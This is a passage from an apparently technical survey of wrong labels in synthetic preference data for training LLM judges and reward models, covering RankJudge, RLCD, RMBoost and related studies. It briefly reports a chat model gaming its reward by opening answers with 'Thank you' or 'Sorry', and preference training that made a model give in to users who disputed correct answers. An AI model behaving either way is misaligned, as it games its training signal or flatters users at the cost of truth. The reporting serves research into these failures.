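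Wu cites this bug as a precedent for undetected label corruption, and writes that corrected ratings selected a different preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Argilla reports a similar figure, about 50%, but attributes it to a change in how it ranked the answers. Before the scores were repaired, Argilla stopped using them and ranked the answers by the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts. That figure includes the effect of the bug, but UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of prompts, so some 2,000 faulty examples could account for only a small part of it.

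A different choice also doesn't mean that the old label was reversed. If several answers have similar ratings, a small change in the scoring rule can change which one comes first, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake. The new winner may also be an answer that wasn't in the old pair, and the old winner may still be better than the answer it was paired with. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the data had been repaired.

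Argilla then trained a chat model, Notus, on the new pairs, using the recipe for an earlier model, Zephyr, and changing only the preference data. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers against a reference, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. If half of Zephyr's labels had been backwards, its training data would have carried almost no information about quality, and new labels should have made a much larger difference. The small gap suggests that many of the changed choices were between answers of similar quality.

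Argilla's staff curated several hundred examples by hand but published no rate of reversed or ambiguous pairs. They started with the highest scores, so the errors they found would not have given a fair estimate of that rate. Sorting by score was a good way to find a bug that produced false top scores, but it would probably have missed one that gave good answers middling scores.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) later re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs, using three reward models instead of people. Two general-purpose models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while the third, trained to assess safety, matched them on only 45.2%. According to the paper, this suggests that the labels favor helpfulness over safety.

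These figures don't give a noise rate either. The general-purpose reward models disagreed with roughly 26% of the labels, but that could reflect errors in the models or in the labels. A safety scorer may also have little basis to choose between two harmless answers, which would leave its agreement near 50% even if the labels were perfect for their purpose. Its agreement was slightly but significantly below chance, so the labels do seem to conflict with safety in some pairs. Whether those labels are wrong depends on what the dataset's user wants to teach.

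### Selene Mini: arguments that contradict their verdict

Errors can also enter after the labels are set, when a model writes reasoning to go with them. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small judge trained on existing datasets with added critiques. For each labeled example, its developers had a model write one critique arguing for the correct judgment and another arguing for an incorrect one. The judge then learned to prefer the critique with the correct judgment.

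The critique didn't match its assigned judgment in 23.7% of the evaluations written for incorrect judgments and 0.8% of those written for correct ones. The paper doesn't explain how the developers measured these rates. It says that they prompted a model to check critiques for consistency and used it to filter the evaluations with correct judgments. The finished judge contradicted itself in about 0.1% of roughly 3,000 benchmark evaluations.

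These rates measure mismatches between an argument and its conclusion, not reversed pairs. They suggest that models often fail to argue for a conclusion when the information they have points to it being wrong, much as GPT-4 struggled to write convincing bad answers for LLMBar. The paper's filter did not remove the mismatched incorrect evaluations. Some of these may give a sound argument for the right answer and then the wrong verdict, and training makes both less likely.

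The two rates also allow a speculative estimate of how many source labels are wrong. Suppose critiques for truly wrong judgments fail at a fixed rate and critiques for truly right ones never fail. The 0.8% failure rate on the supposedly correct side must then come from wrong source labels. The ratio of wrong to right labels would be 0.8 to 23.7, so about 3.3% of the labels would be wrong.

The share of wrong labels is lower if critiques for truly right judgments sometimes fail too. It could also be considerably higher, because wrong labels are probably more common when two answers are close, and a model can more easily argue for the wrong side of a close comparison. The calculation still shows that a model's failure to defend a label gives some information about whether the label is right.

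### Why the rates can't be averaged

The checks counted different things, and only PairPref's separates reversals from unclear cases.

| Check | Items examined | Was the label visible? | Reversed | Ambiguous or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, LLMBar | 80 answer pairs, after inspection and repair | No | No count | Readers disagreed on 5 (6%) |
| Lu and colleagues, PairPref | 200 pairs of situations, 107 of them partly or wholly rewritten | No | 16 (8%) | 4 (2%) |
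| Wang and colleagues, value dilemmas | Options in 200 dilemmas | Yes | Up to 1.7% of options | Included in the 1.7% |
| Argilla, UltraFeedback | Answers sorted by score | Yes | No count; about 2,000 faulty examples | No count |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Critiques written for a given judgment | Not stated | Not applicable | Mismatch in 23.7% (wrong judgment) and 0.8% (right judgment) |

The average of PairPref's 8% and the 1.7% for value dilemmas, about 5%, would not describe any actual dataset. One rate counts items whose two labels are both wrong, and the other counts individual wrong labels. Also, only the annotators who checked the dilemmas saw the labels.

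PairPref's average reversal rate of 8% is misleading because it depends on how many items Lu and colleagues rewrote. The audit found reversals in 15% of the rewritten items and in none of the 93 untouched ones. The true rate for items like the untouched ones could still be as high as about 3%. But the researchers may have left those items alone because they looked sound, so this limit can't be applied to everything GPT-5.5 wrote.

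Selection matters in the same way for LLMBar, where the ChatGPT filter probably raised the share of wrong labels and the researchers' reading then lowered it. To measure the noise rate of a new set of constructed pairs, a developer would need a random sample taken before any filtering, judged by checkers who can't see the labels and can call a pair a tie. If the developer then filters the pairs, the sample should be large enough to show what share of the reversed, ambiguous and correct pairs the filter removed.

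## RankJudge: a human audit and a training test on the noisiest pairs

Researchers at Layer 6 AI and the University of Toronto audited a sample of 120 pairs from *RankJudge*, their generator of test material for judges. They flagged 17, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. A small model trained on hard pairs also became a much worse judge than one trained on easy pairs. The researchers read this as further evidence of wrong labels among the hard pairs, but hard pairs differ from easy ones in other ways too.

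### How the generator builds a pair

Each pair consists of two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote both. Its instructions for the worse conversation called for one particular flaw in exactly one of the assistant's turns. There are seven possible flaws:

- contradicting an earlier answer
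- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled paragraph
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user means
- refusing a question that the document answers

In one pair about an image-generation paper, the user asks whether certain indicator variables are learned. The assistant in the worse conversation explains how they are set but says it can't determine whether backpropagation includes them. The paper states plainly that backpropagation excludes them, and the assistant in the better conversation says so.

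When a recipe inserts an error into a good answer, a judge can find it by looking for the one place where the texts differ. To prevent this, GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, each from its own turn-by-turn plan. The better conversation also had to include a situation in which the flaw could have occurred. If the flaw was an invented answer, for instance, the user in the better conversation also asked something the document didn't cover, and the assistant admitted that it didn't know. But a better conversation written from scratch can have a flaw of its own.

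A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Each pair therefore has three labels, and any of them can be wrong.

### The automatic checks

GPT-5.5 also checked the 1,200 candidates, knowing the intended labels. The coherence check tested whether each plan could work. For example, a plan would fail if the assistant was supposed to skip a needed clarification but the user asked only precise questions. The adherence check tested whether each conversation followed its plan, with the flaw in the planned turn and nowhere else. The grounding check split every assistant turn except the flawed one into factual claims and compared each claim with the document.

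| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | – | 1,200 |
| Coherence | 6 | 1,194 |
| Adherence | 163 | 1,031 |
| Grounding | 210 | 821 |
| All judges right or all wrong | 118 | 703 |
| Flagged in the human audit | 17 | 686 |
| Hardest 5% | 34 | 652 |

Most of the adherence failures were in pairs that needed a muddled answer. GPT-5.5 often wrote these answers too clearly, and the check rejected 130 of the 174 pairs.

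The adherence prompt checks whether the better conversation shows the virtue opposite to the planned flaw, but not whether it has any of the other six flaws. The grounding check would catch most invented facts, but an evasive answer in a supposedly better conversation could pass both checks.

GPT-5.5 was also checking its own writing, but there is no sign that this made the check more lenient. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, 131 of the 150 pairs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote (87%) passed, compared with 68% of GPT-5.5's own.

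The researchers then had 21 judges evaluate the remaining pairs and removed the 118 that all the judges got right or all got wrong, because these can't help to rank judges. They note that pairs every judge gets wrong are likely to be mislabeled, but they don't say how many of the 118 every judge got wrong. In 41 of them, the flaw was a missing clarification, a type that made up 16% of the published pairs. The weakest judges named this flaw about 15 percentage points less often than it occurred, so they hardly ever recognised it. Most of these 41 were therefore probably pairs that every judge got wrong.

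### What the audit counted

The researchers describe the 120 audited pairs as a uniform random sample of the 703. They labeled the pairs themselves, in separate bundles of 20. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between them can't be measured. The 17 flagged pairs are 14% of the sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 21%.

The auditors used "noise" for any pair that didn't match its intended verdict, turn or flaw type, and "ambiguous" for a pair whose flaw could belong to more than one type. The published counts combine the two and don't show how many pairs are reversed. If the flaw is in the wrong turn or has the wrong name, the conversation marked worse can still be the worse one. If that conversation has no clear flaw, the two may be equally good. A pair would be reversed if, for instance, the conversation marked better contained the only real flaw. The 17 pairs may include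 few reversed ones, or none.

In the appendix's breakdown by flaw type, 11 of the 17 flagged pairs were missing clarifications. A random sample of 120 would contain about 23 pairs of this type, so the auditors flagged nearly half of them. They flagged 6 of the roughly 97 other pairs, or about 6%.

Missing clarifications probably fail so often because the flaw requires an ambiguous question. If the user's meaning is clear, an assistant that answers directly has done nothing wrong, and one that asks for clarification only causes delay. The audit offers some support for this. In some pairs, the simulated user was told to ask vague questions, which makes real ambiguity more likely. The sample should have included about 19 such pairs, and the auditors flagged none. But the numbers are small, and most of the missing clarifications may not have involved such users.

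The audit was not blind. For each pair, the auditors saw the intended labels, the plans, and the verdicts and reasoning of all 21 judges. They were instructed to start with pairs that nearly all judges missed or that split the judges evenly, and to skim those where the judges agreed with the label. When strong judges chose the wrong conversation, the auditors used another language model to help them look for a competing flaw in the other conversation.

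This procedure is a sensible way to find errors with limited time, but it is likely to miss errors in easy pairs, so the 14% may be too low. Flagged pairs would also be somewhat concentrated among the hard pairs even if wrong labels were spread evenly. But the appendix calls the audited pairs a "candidate noisy slice". If the researchers chose them because they looked suspicious, 14% is too high for the full set.

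The rate also excludes the pairs on which all judges agreed. If the 41 missing-clarification pairs among them had faulty labels and the other 77 had correct ones, the rate among all 821 pairs that passed the automatic checks would be about 17%.

### How the difficulty rating works

The researchers rated judges and pairs on one scale, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. It treats each judgment as a match, which the judge wins by getting all three labels right and the pair wins otherwise. Judge j has strength θ_j, pair q has strength θ_q, and the probability that the judge wins is

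P(j is right about q) = θ_j / (θ_j + θ_q)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, and the researchers convert those strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten times the pair's strength and should judge it correctly 10 times in 11.

When every judge has evaluated every pair, a pair's rank depends only on how many judges missed it. A pair missed by ten strong judges gets the same rating as one missed by ten weak judges.

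A wrong label makes a pair look hard. Suppose each of the 21 judges identifies the real flaw 70% of the time. On average, about 6 judges will get a correctly labeled pair wrong. If the label is wrong, the 15 or so judges who find the real flaw all count as mistaken, and the others get credit only if their error matches the label. The same is true when the label has the right verdict but the wrong flaw type.

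Wrong labels are also more common among hard items in other datasets. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined 5,984 questions that people had re-annotated from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The 6% with suspect answer keys averaged 1.86 on the study's difficulty scale, compared with −0.10 for the rest. For preference data, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement about the label.

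A pair can also be hard when its label is correct. In RankJudge, missing clarifications had the highest median difficulty (1525), followed by muddled answers (1475), while refusals and invented answers were far easier (both 849). The audited sample probably included about six muddled answers, and the auditors flagged only one. Muddled answers are hard to judge because they contain all the right facts in a poor order.

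### Finding wrong labels by their difficulty

To reduce the noise, RankJudge drops the hardest 5% of pairs from the published benchmark. In 23 of the 34 pairs removed, the flaw was a missing clarification. The cut removed 18% of the remaining pairs of that type and 2% of all others, so it mostly filtered out one kind of flaw.

Removing 34 pairs can't have eliminated most of the doubtful labels. If 14% of the 583 unaudited pairs were faulty, that is about 83 pairs. Even if all 34 removed pairs were faulty, about 49 would remain among the 652 published pairs, or 7.5%. A larger cut would catch more faulty pairs but also discard more of the valid hard pairs, which best separate strong judges.

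Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, show that the same kind of data can be used better by taking into account which models miss an item. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Their model gives the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a controls how steeply the curve changes, and c and d are the values it approaches at very low and very high ability. They fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If an item is hard but correctly labeled, the strongest models tend to agree with the label, and d = 1 fits better. If agreement falls as ability rises, d = 0 fits better and the label is suspect. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a review of methods for finding annotation errors, cites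 earlier evidence that items which better models miss more often tend to have such errors.

Of the 200 items that this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled. Ranking items by how many models disagreed with the label, which is close to RankJudge's difficulty rating, gave 73.5%. These figures leave out items where the choice was a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, based on other strong models' arguments, and it may make the same mistakes they do. That probably favors a method that relies on strong models.

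The method also needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 85% with 15, so a panel of RankJudge's size would lose some of the advantage. And it can flag valid items when weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. This seems to have happened with 6 of 165 graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts.

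Some of the benchmarks consist of constructed pairs. In the chat section of RM-Bench, the worse answer is a copy of a good one with factual errors added. Although people had verified these pairs, Land and Bikel flagged 15% of the easy versions, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. The hard versions set a short correct answer against a detailed one with an error, and the extra detail can help a reader more than the error hurts. In RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, one section uses altered prompts to produce off-topic answers, much like the Self-Taught Evaluators recipe, and the method flagged 10% of it. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or a matter of taste, so the share of pairs with a real problem is probably somewhat lower than the share flagged.

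### The training test

For the training test, the RankJudge researchers set the audited pairs aside and divided the other 583 by difficulty into the hardest fifth, the next fifth and the remaining three fifths. They drew 100 pairs from each band and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with identical settings and five passes through the data. The model learned to output which conversation was better, which turn was flawed and the type of flaw, without reasoning first. The researchers then tested it on the audited pairs they had labeled clean.

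The judge trained on the easiest band got all three labels right more than twice as often as the one trained on the hardest band. The judge trained on the middle band scored in between.

Wrong labels could produce a gap of this size. The hardest fifth of the audit sample would be 24 pairs. If all 17 flagged pairs were among them, about 70% of the pairs in the hardest training band would have faulty labels. That is the worst case, but the audit found few problems among easier pairs.

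The hardest band also had a different mix of flaws, with many missing clarifications and few refusals or invented answers, so a judge trained on it would get little practice at naming refusals. Removing the 17 flagged pairs added to this disadvantage by making the test set easier. If all 17 came from the hardest fifth, the 103 clean pairs would include about 7 from that fifth, 24 from the next and 72 from the easiest three. The easiest band would then be the closest match to the test set.

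The middle band's result is also hard to explain by noise alone. If almost all the wrong labels are in the hardest fifth, the middle band should be nearly as clean as the easiest one, yet its judge scored lower. The lower score may be partly due to chance, because the researchers trained only one judge per band.

### Whether difficulty alone could explain the gap

Hard pairs might train a small model badly even if every label were right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they trained chat models with direct preference optimization. They rated a pair as difficult if a model trained on the other half of the data gave its label a low probability. Leaving out the most difficult 40% or 50% of pairs improved all four models they tested, on both datasets.

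Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs to test whether wrong labels were responsible. This didn't help, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But flipping helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would make 70% wrong. Their better evidence is that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Model size doesn't change which labels are wrong, so this suggests that difficulty itself matters, unless larger models are less affected by wrong labels.

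In other settings, difficult examples are the most useful ones. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones. With their method, a model learns from the contrast between its successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it always solves. The RankJudge test instead trained the model to copy given labels.

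*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that RankJudge lacks. It describes a translation system that must use prescribed terms. The easy and hard training sets were the same size and had passed the same quality checks. Term accuracy was 78.7% after training on only easy examples and 89.9% after training on only hard ones. Translation is a different task, but the result shows that hard examples can be the better training data when their quality is comparable.

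Difficulty can therefore help or harm, and the RankJudge test can't show how much of its gap came from wrong labels. Separating the effects of difficulty and wrong labels would require hard pairs whose labels people have verified. The researchers could measure the effect of difficulty by training one judge on these pairs and another on verified easy pairs with the same mix of flaws. They could then measure the effect of noise by corrupting some labels in the hard set and training again. The test set would also need enough verified hard pairs.

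Collecting 100 clean hard pairs could take a lot of work. If 70% of the hardest fifth were faulty, auditors would have to read about 340 such pairs, and the whole RankJudge run produced only about 140 of them. It would take less work to check the 100 hard pairs already used for training, correct their labels where possible, and train two judges on the same conversations, one with the original labels and one with the corrected labels. Any consistent difference between the judges would come from the labels.

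## RLCD and RMBoost: fixing the label before the answer is written

A developer can make a synthetic pair by sampling two ordinary answers to a prompt and asking a model which is better. These answers resemble the ones a judge will later compare, but they are often so close in quality that the labeling model has little basis for choosing. If a model instead writes the two answers to differ, the labels should be right more often, but the pairs will be less like the ones the judge will compare.

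### Opposite prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each request under two prompts that differed in a few words. Just before the answer, one prompt described the coming response as, for example, thoughtful, and the other as thoughtless. They labeled the answer to the first prompt "better". They used the 7- and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta that had not been trained to follow instructions.

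The two prompts should make the answers differ as much as possible in the chosen quality but otherwise be as similar as possible, so that a reward model has no other difference to learn from. In early trials, some prompts mentioned politeness, and the trained chat model soon learned to raise its reward by opening most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues removed many of the mentions of politeness.

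For comparison, the same LLaMA models chose between two ordinary answers. In one conversation about ruining someone's reputation, both ordinary answers helped the user spread an insulting claim. LLaMA-7B gave one of them a 58% chance of being the better answer, a stronger preference than it showed on most pairs. When the two answers were written under opposite prompts, one called the claim a bad idea and the other encouraged it.

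### How often the labels were right

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of pairs and tested it on 2,000 human-labeled examples from HH-RLHF. They also trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often its preferences matched the synthetic labels.

| LLaMA size and source of labels | Reward model's accuracy, harmlessness | Reward model's accuracy, helpfulness | Agreement with labels, harmlessness | Agreement with labels, helpfulness |
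|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, opposite prompts | 52.4% | 64.4% | 54% | 68% |
| 7B, model's choice | 35.6% | 60.6% | 44% | 56% |
| 30B, opposite prompts | 55.9% | 66.7% | 60% | 74% |
| 30B, model's choice | 45.7% | 66.2% | 46% | 66% |

Opposite prompts did better in every column, but on harmlessness the resulting reward models barely predicted human choices. With 2,000 examples, sampling error is about two points either way, so 52.4% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

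The 35.6% is odder because it is far below chance. Reversing all of that reward model's preferences would have given 64.4% accuracy, higher than any of the four, so LLaMA-7B's labels contained a strong systematic error. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Their questions to the labeler also asked for helpfulness to some degree, which can conflict with harmlessness. When they added worked examples to the questions, accuracy at 30B rose to 57.0%, slightly above the 55.9% for opposite prompts. The advantage of constructed labels at that size therefore depended partly on how Yang and colleagues questioned the labeler.

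The last two columns come closest to measuring label accuracy directly, but the reward model that checked the labels also makes mistakes. If it misjudges 20% of pairs, independently of the labels, the correction for auditor error gives noise rates for the constructed harmlessness labels of 43% with the 7B writer and 33% with the 30B writer. The helpfulness rates are 20% and 10%. If it misjudges 26% of pairs, the helpfulness rates fall to about 12% and zero, but the harmlessness rates fall only to 42% and 29%. Ambiguous pairs account for some of this noise, but LLaMA also seems to have failed quite often to follow the description in its prompt.

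### The relabeling test

The two methods differ in both their pairs and their labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the pairs from the opposite prompts and replaced only the labels, using LLaMA's own choice between the two finished answers. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the two chat models' answers on 1,000 prompts per task.

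| Task | 7B: constructed labels vs relabeled | 30B: constructed labels vs relabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% – 14.0% | 54.6% – 45.4% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 75.8% – 24.2% | 53.2% – 46.8% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% – 13.7% | 47.3% – 52.7% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% – 11.2% | 36.4% – 63.6% |

At 7B, constructed labels did much better on every task. LLaMA-7B could evidently write a better and a worse answer much more reliably than it could tell them apart. At 30B, the results were close on three tasks, and relabeling was clearly better on story outlines. So the better source of labels depends on how good the labeler is, and a 2023 ranking of the two methods may not hold for later models.

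LLaMA's labels were probabilities, and LLaMA-7B's were often near 50%, which may have left the reward model with only weak preferences to learn. But weak preferences alone don't seem to explain the result. When Yang and colleagues rounded such probabilities to plain labels on ordinary pairs, the chat model trained on them still lost to the one trained on pairs from opposite prompts, by 85.3% to 14.7% on harmlessness.

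The outline result is less certain than it looks because it depends on GPT-4's judgments. In the comparison with ordinary pairs at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the outlines produced with the model-labeled data 64.1% of the time, but people who compared 200 outlines slightly preferred those produced with the ordinary pairs. The larger LLaMA also wrote the pairs it relabeled, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a better labeler.

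### Labeler strength and the gap between answers

Yang and colleagues also give a simple model of the tradeoff. Answer quality varies across samples with a standard deviation of 1. A labeler perceives each answer's quality with an independent error of the same standard deviation and picks the answer that seems better. The labeler is right 75% of the time on two ordinary answers to the same prompt, but only 52.8% of the time when their true qualities are within 0.2 of each other.

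Opposite prompts shift the average qualities apart by some gap g. A label set by intention is wrong whenever chance variation outweighs the gap, which happens with probability

Φ(−g/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 3, this is 1.7%. Constructed labels then do a little better even on the close pairs, with 57.4% right, because the answer meant to be better is still more likely to be so.

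The drawback is that close pairs nearly disappear. Under the same assumptions, the two responses are within 0.2 of each other in about 11% of ordinary pairs, but in only about 1% of pairs with a gap of 3. A judge trained on pairs with that gap therefore sees almost no close calls.

In the same model, relabeling helps most when the labeler is good and the writer has produced only a small difference. With a gap of 1, labels by intention are wrong 24% of the time, compared with 21% for the labeler and about 12% for a labeler with half the error. With a gap of 3, labels by intention are wrong only 1.7% of the time, so even a good labeler has almost nothing to correct. The original labeler would mislabel about 6% of these pairs, and the better one about 2%.

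Yang and colleagues suggest giving larger models prompts that contrast less, since these models' answers probably vary less and they can label closer pairs correctly. In their own experiments, Yang and colleagues used the same prompts for the 30B model as for the 7B one.

### RMBoost: rewriting the first answer

RMBoost, by Shen and colleagues at Google, starts with one ordinary answer. The developers choose a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model is shown the first answer and writes a second one to match the label. The instructions list the qualities that count, which for long answers to factual questions are relevance and coherence, faithfulness to the source passages, and completeness. To write a worse answer, the model first picks a few of these qualities and then makes the answer worse on them.

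Only the second answer comes from unusual instructions, whereas opposite prompts alter both. Shen and colleagues argue that RMBoost's pairs therefore stay closer to real ones, and they support this with a reweighting factor. Training on synthetic data is equivalent to training on real data in which each example has a weight β, the probability of that example in the synthetic data divided by its probability in the real data. If β is 1 everywhere, the synthetic data are as good as real data. For RMBoost,

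β = [Pr(l) / Pr\*(l | x, y₁, y₂)] × [Pr(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) / Pr(y₂ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, l is the chosen label and I is the instruction for the rewrite. Pr\* is the probability that people would give these two answers that label. The second fraction measures how unusual the rewritten answer is, and is large if a model would hardly ever write such an answer unprompted.

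The first fraction depends on how likely the label is to be right. Suppose both labels are equally likely beforehand. If people would agree with the label 95% of the time, the fraction is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the writer was supposed to make the answer worse but improved it, people might agree only 5% of the time, and the fraction is 10. A large β means that such labeled pairs are far more common in the synthetic data than they would be in real data.

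Shen and colleagues drop this first fraction because a developer can swap the two answers together with the label, which makes both labels equally common. Swapping balances the dataset as a whole, but Pr\* refers to two particular answers, and only one label is right for them. The fraction equals 1 only if people are as likely to give the chosen label as the method is. The derivation also treats l as the true label, so it assumes that the writer follows its instruction, although in reversed pairs the writer doesn't. The factor for model-labeled pairs keeps its error term, so the comparison favors the constructed methods from the start.

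On the generated data, RMBoost's median β was closer to 1 than the median for the opposite prompts. Because the label term has dropped out, this is evidence about how natural the answers are and doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. RMBoost's β values also ranged more widely. Shen and colleagues read this as a sign of diversity, but it also means some pairs lie far from the real distribution.

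### RMBoost's results and its optional filter

Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L to write the answers and trained four small reward models on three datasets: long factual answers, summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback. People labeled the test data for the first two, and GPT-4 labeled it for UltraFeedback.

Reward models trained only on synthetic pairs did better with RMBoost than with pairs that PaLM 2-L had only labeled, in all twelve combinations of dataset and reward model and by an average of 4.7 points. Compared with pairs made using opposite prompts, RMBoost did better in seven combinations, worse in four and the same in one, with an average lead of half a point. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from deciding the label in advance, which both methods do, and little from rewriting.

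Training on synthetic pairs alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. Adding synthetic pairs to real ones often helped, but accuracy fell in a small trial with seven synthetic pairs for every real one.

Shen and colleagues describe no human check of the labels, but they do have an optional filter. A model compares the finished answers, and the developers drop the pair if the verdict contradicts the intended label. The filter removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but less than 5% of those from opposite prompts. They say this is because opposite prompts change only one quality at a time. Another plausible reason is that a rewritten answer stays close to the original, which makes the pair harder to judge.

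Both figures are the share of pairs the checker rejected, which can differ from the share that were mislabeled. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the label's, the share rejected is at least as large as the share mislabeled, so fewer than 5% of the labels from opposite prompts would be wrong, far below the rates suggested for LLaMA. This is plausible because PaLM 2-L was a much stronger writer and had detailed guidelines to follow, but a checker that makes the same mistakes as the writer would miss some errors. For RMBoost, a checker that misjudges 20% of close pairs would reject 25% of them even if only about 8% were mislabeled. The prompt for long answers also allowed the checker to call two answers equal, so the rejected quarter probably includes ambiguous pairs.

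Skipping the filter made little difference. With real data mixed in, one reward model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 67.4% on long answers and from 90.2% to 89.1% on UltraFeedback, and it didn't change on summaries. Replacing the named qualities with a plain request for a good or bad answer lowered accuracy more, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The wrong labels may have had little effect on the reward model, or the filter may have removed mostly correct ones.

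### Comparisons with newer models

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran RMBoost with newer writers and a small reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen3-14B as the writer, the reward model scored 75.2 on RewardBench, compared with 71.8 when it was trained on pairs that Qwen3-14B had only labeled. With GPT-4o, RMBoost scored 67.3 and labeling alone scored 70.3. The two models are about equally good judges on this benchmark, with scores of 83.9 and 82.4, so the labeler's strength can't explain the difference. The two methods also used different answers, since RMBoost's writer revised its own and the labeled ones came from four other models.

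*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer modern counterpart to the relabeling test. Its labels were based on model size alone, with the answer from a 3-billion-parameter model always marked as better than the answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. A chat model trained on the original labels averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, and one trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9. Relabeling with GPT-4o, a far stronger model than either writer, therefore changed about a fifth of the labels but brought no overall gain. The disputed pairs may mostly have been close in quality, so that a model would learn little from either label.

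Geng and colleagues also varied the quality gap within pairs by building 21 datasets from models of different sizes. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. A wider gap than that only makes the pairs less realistic. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse than it was before. Both paired a 72-billion-parameter model with another large one, so even the answers marked worse were much better than the trained model's own.

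Better writers can make ordinary pairs less useful. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports no gain from model-judged pairs when all the writers were so good that their answers differed too little in quality. Mixing judged pairs with pairs labeled by model size worked best. However, these experiments trained chat models, and a judge may need close pairs more than a chat model does.

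### Small edits with a fixed label

Some developers try to get an accurate label without a wide gap between the two answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) has a stronger model revise an answer with as few changes as possible, and labels the revision as better. The two answers are much more alike than when the stronger model writes an answer from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to the losing answer of a model-labeled pair. In one example, a model asked for the last element of a Python list gave L[0], which returns the first. The revision changes this to L[-1] and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so a reward model can't rank the pair by length or style. Adding such pairs to the training data raised the RewardBench score from 72.7 to 76.8 with GPT-4o as the reviser, and from 75.7 to 78.7 with Qwen3-14B, though part of the gain may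 come from having more data.

These labels are hard to check. When Qwen3-14B scored the two versions without further information, it often gave them equal or nearly equal scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave it the original answer's score and the record of the revision, including the reasons for it. The score differences grew, and the reward model trained on the new scores did better on RewardBench, at 78.7 compared with 75.8. But this information also shows the scorer which answer is supposed to be better, so it may well give a revision a higher score even if the revision introduces a new mistake.

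### Other differences between the writers

Even when every label is right, a model can learn something unintended from how the pairs were made. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every answer marked better and Qwen3-0.6B every answer marked worse. When users objected to correct answers to factual questions, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

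These pairs made up about half of the preference data for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the full set raised the model's rate of giving in from 12% to 32%. Training on the size-labeled pairs alone raised it to 35%, and training on them with every label reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1, with answers from many models, produced less than half of the full set's increase.

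An audit of the labels would have missed this. Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in the dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant abandoned a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, so the difference seems to be spread thinly over the data. Having one model write both answers avoids differences between models, but differences between the prompts can still show up in the answers, as LLaMA's habit of saying "Thank you" and "Sorry" showed.

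## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

Developers rarely know the noise rate of a constructed dataset, so they can't easily tell how much harm its wrong labels do. To measure the effect of wrong labels, researchers flip a chosen share of the labels in an existing dataset and train reward models on the result. These models usually still rank most answers correctly when 20% of the labels are flipped, and often when 30% are. Simple arithmetic explains this result only for random flips, and the errors in constructed labels are probably not random.

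### Why random flips preserve the order

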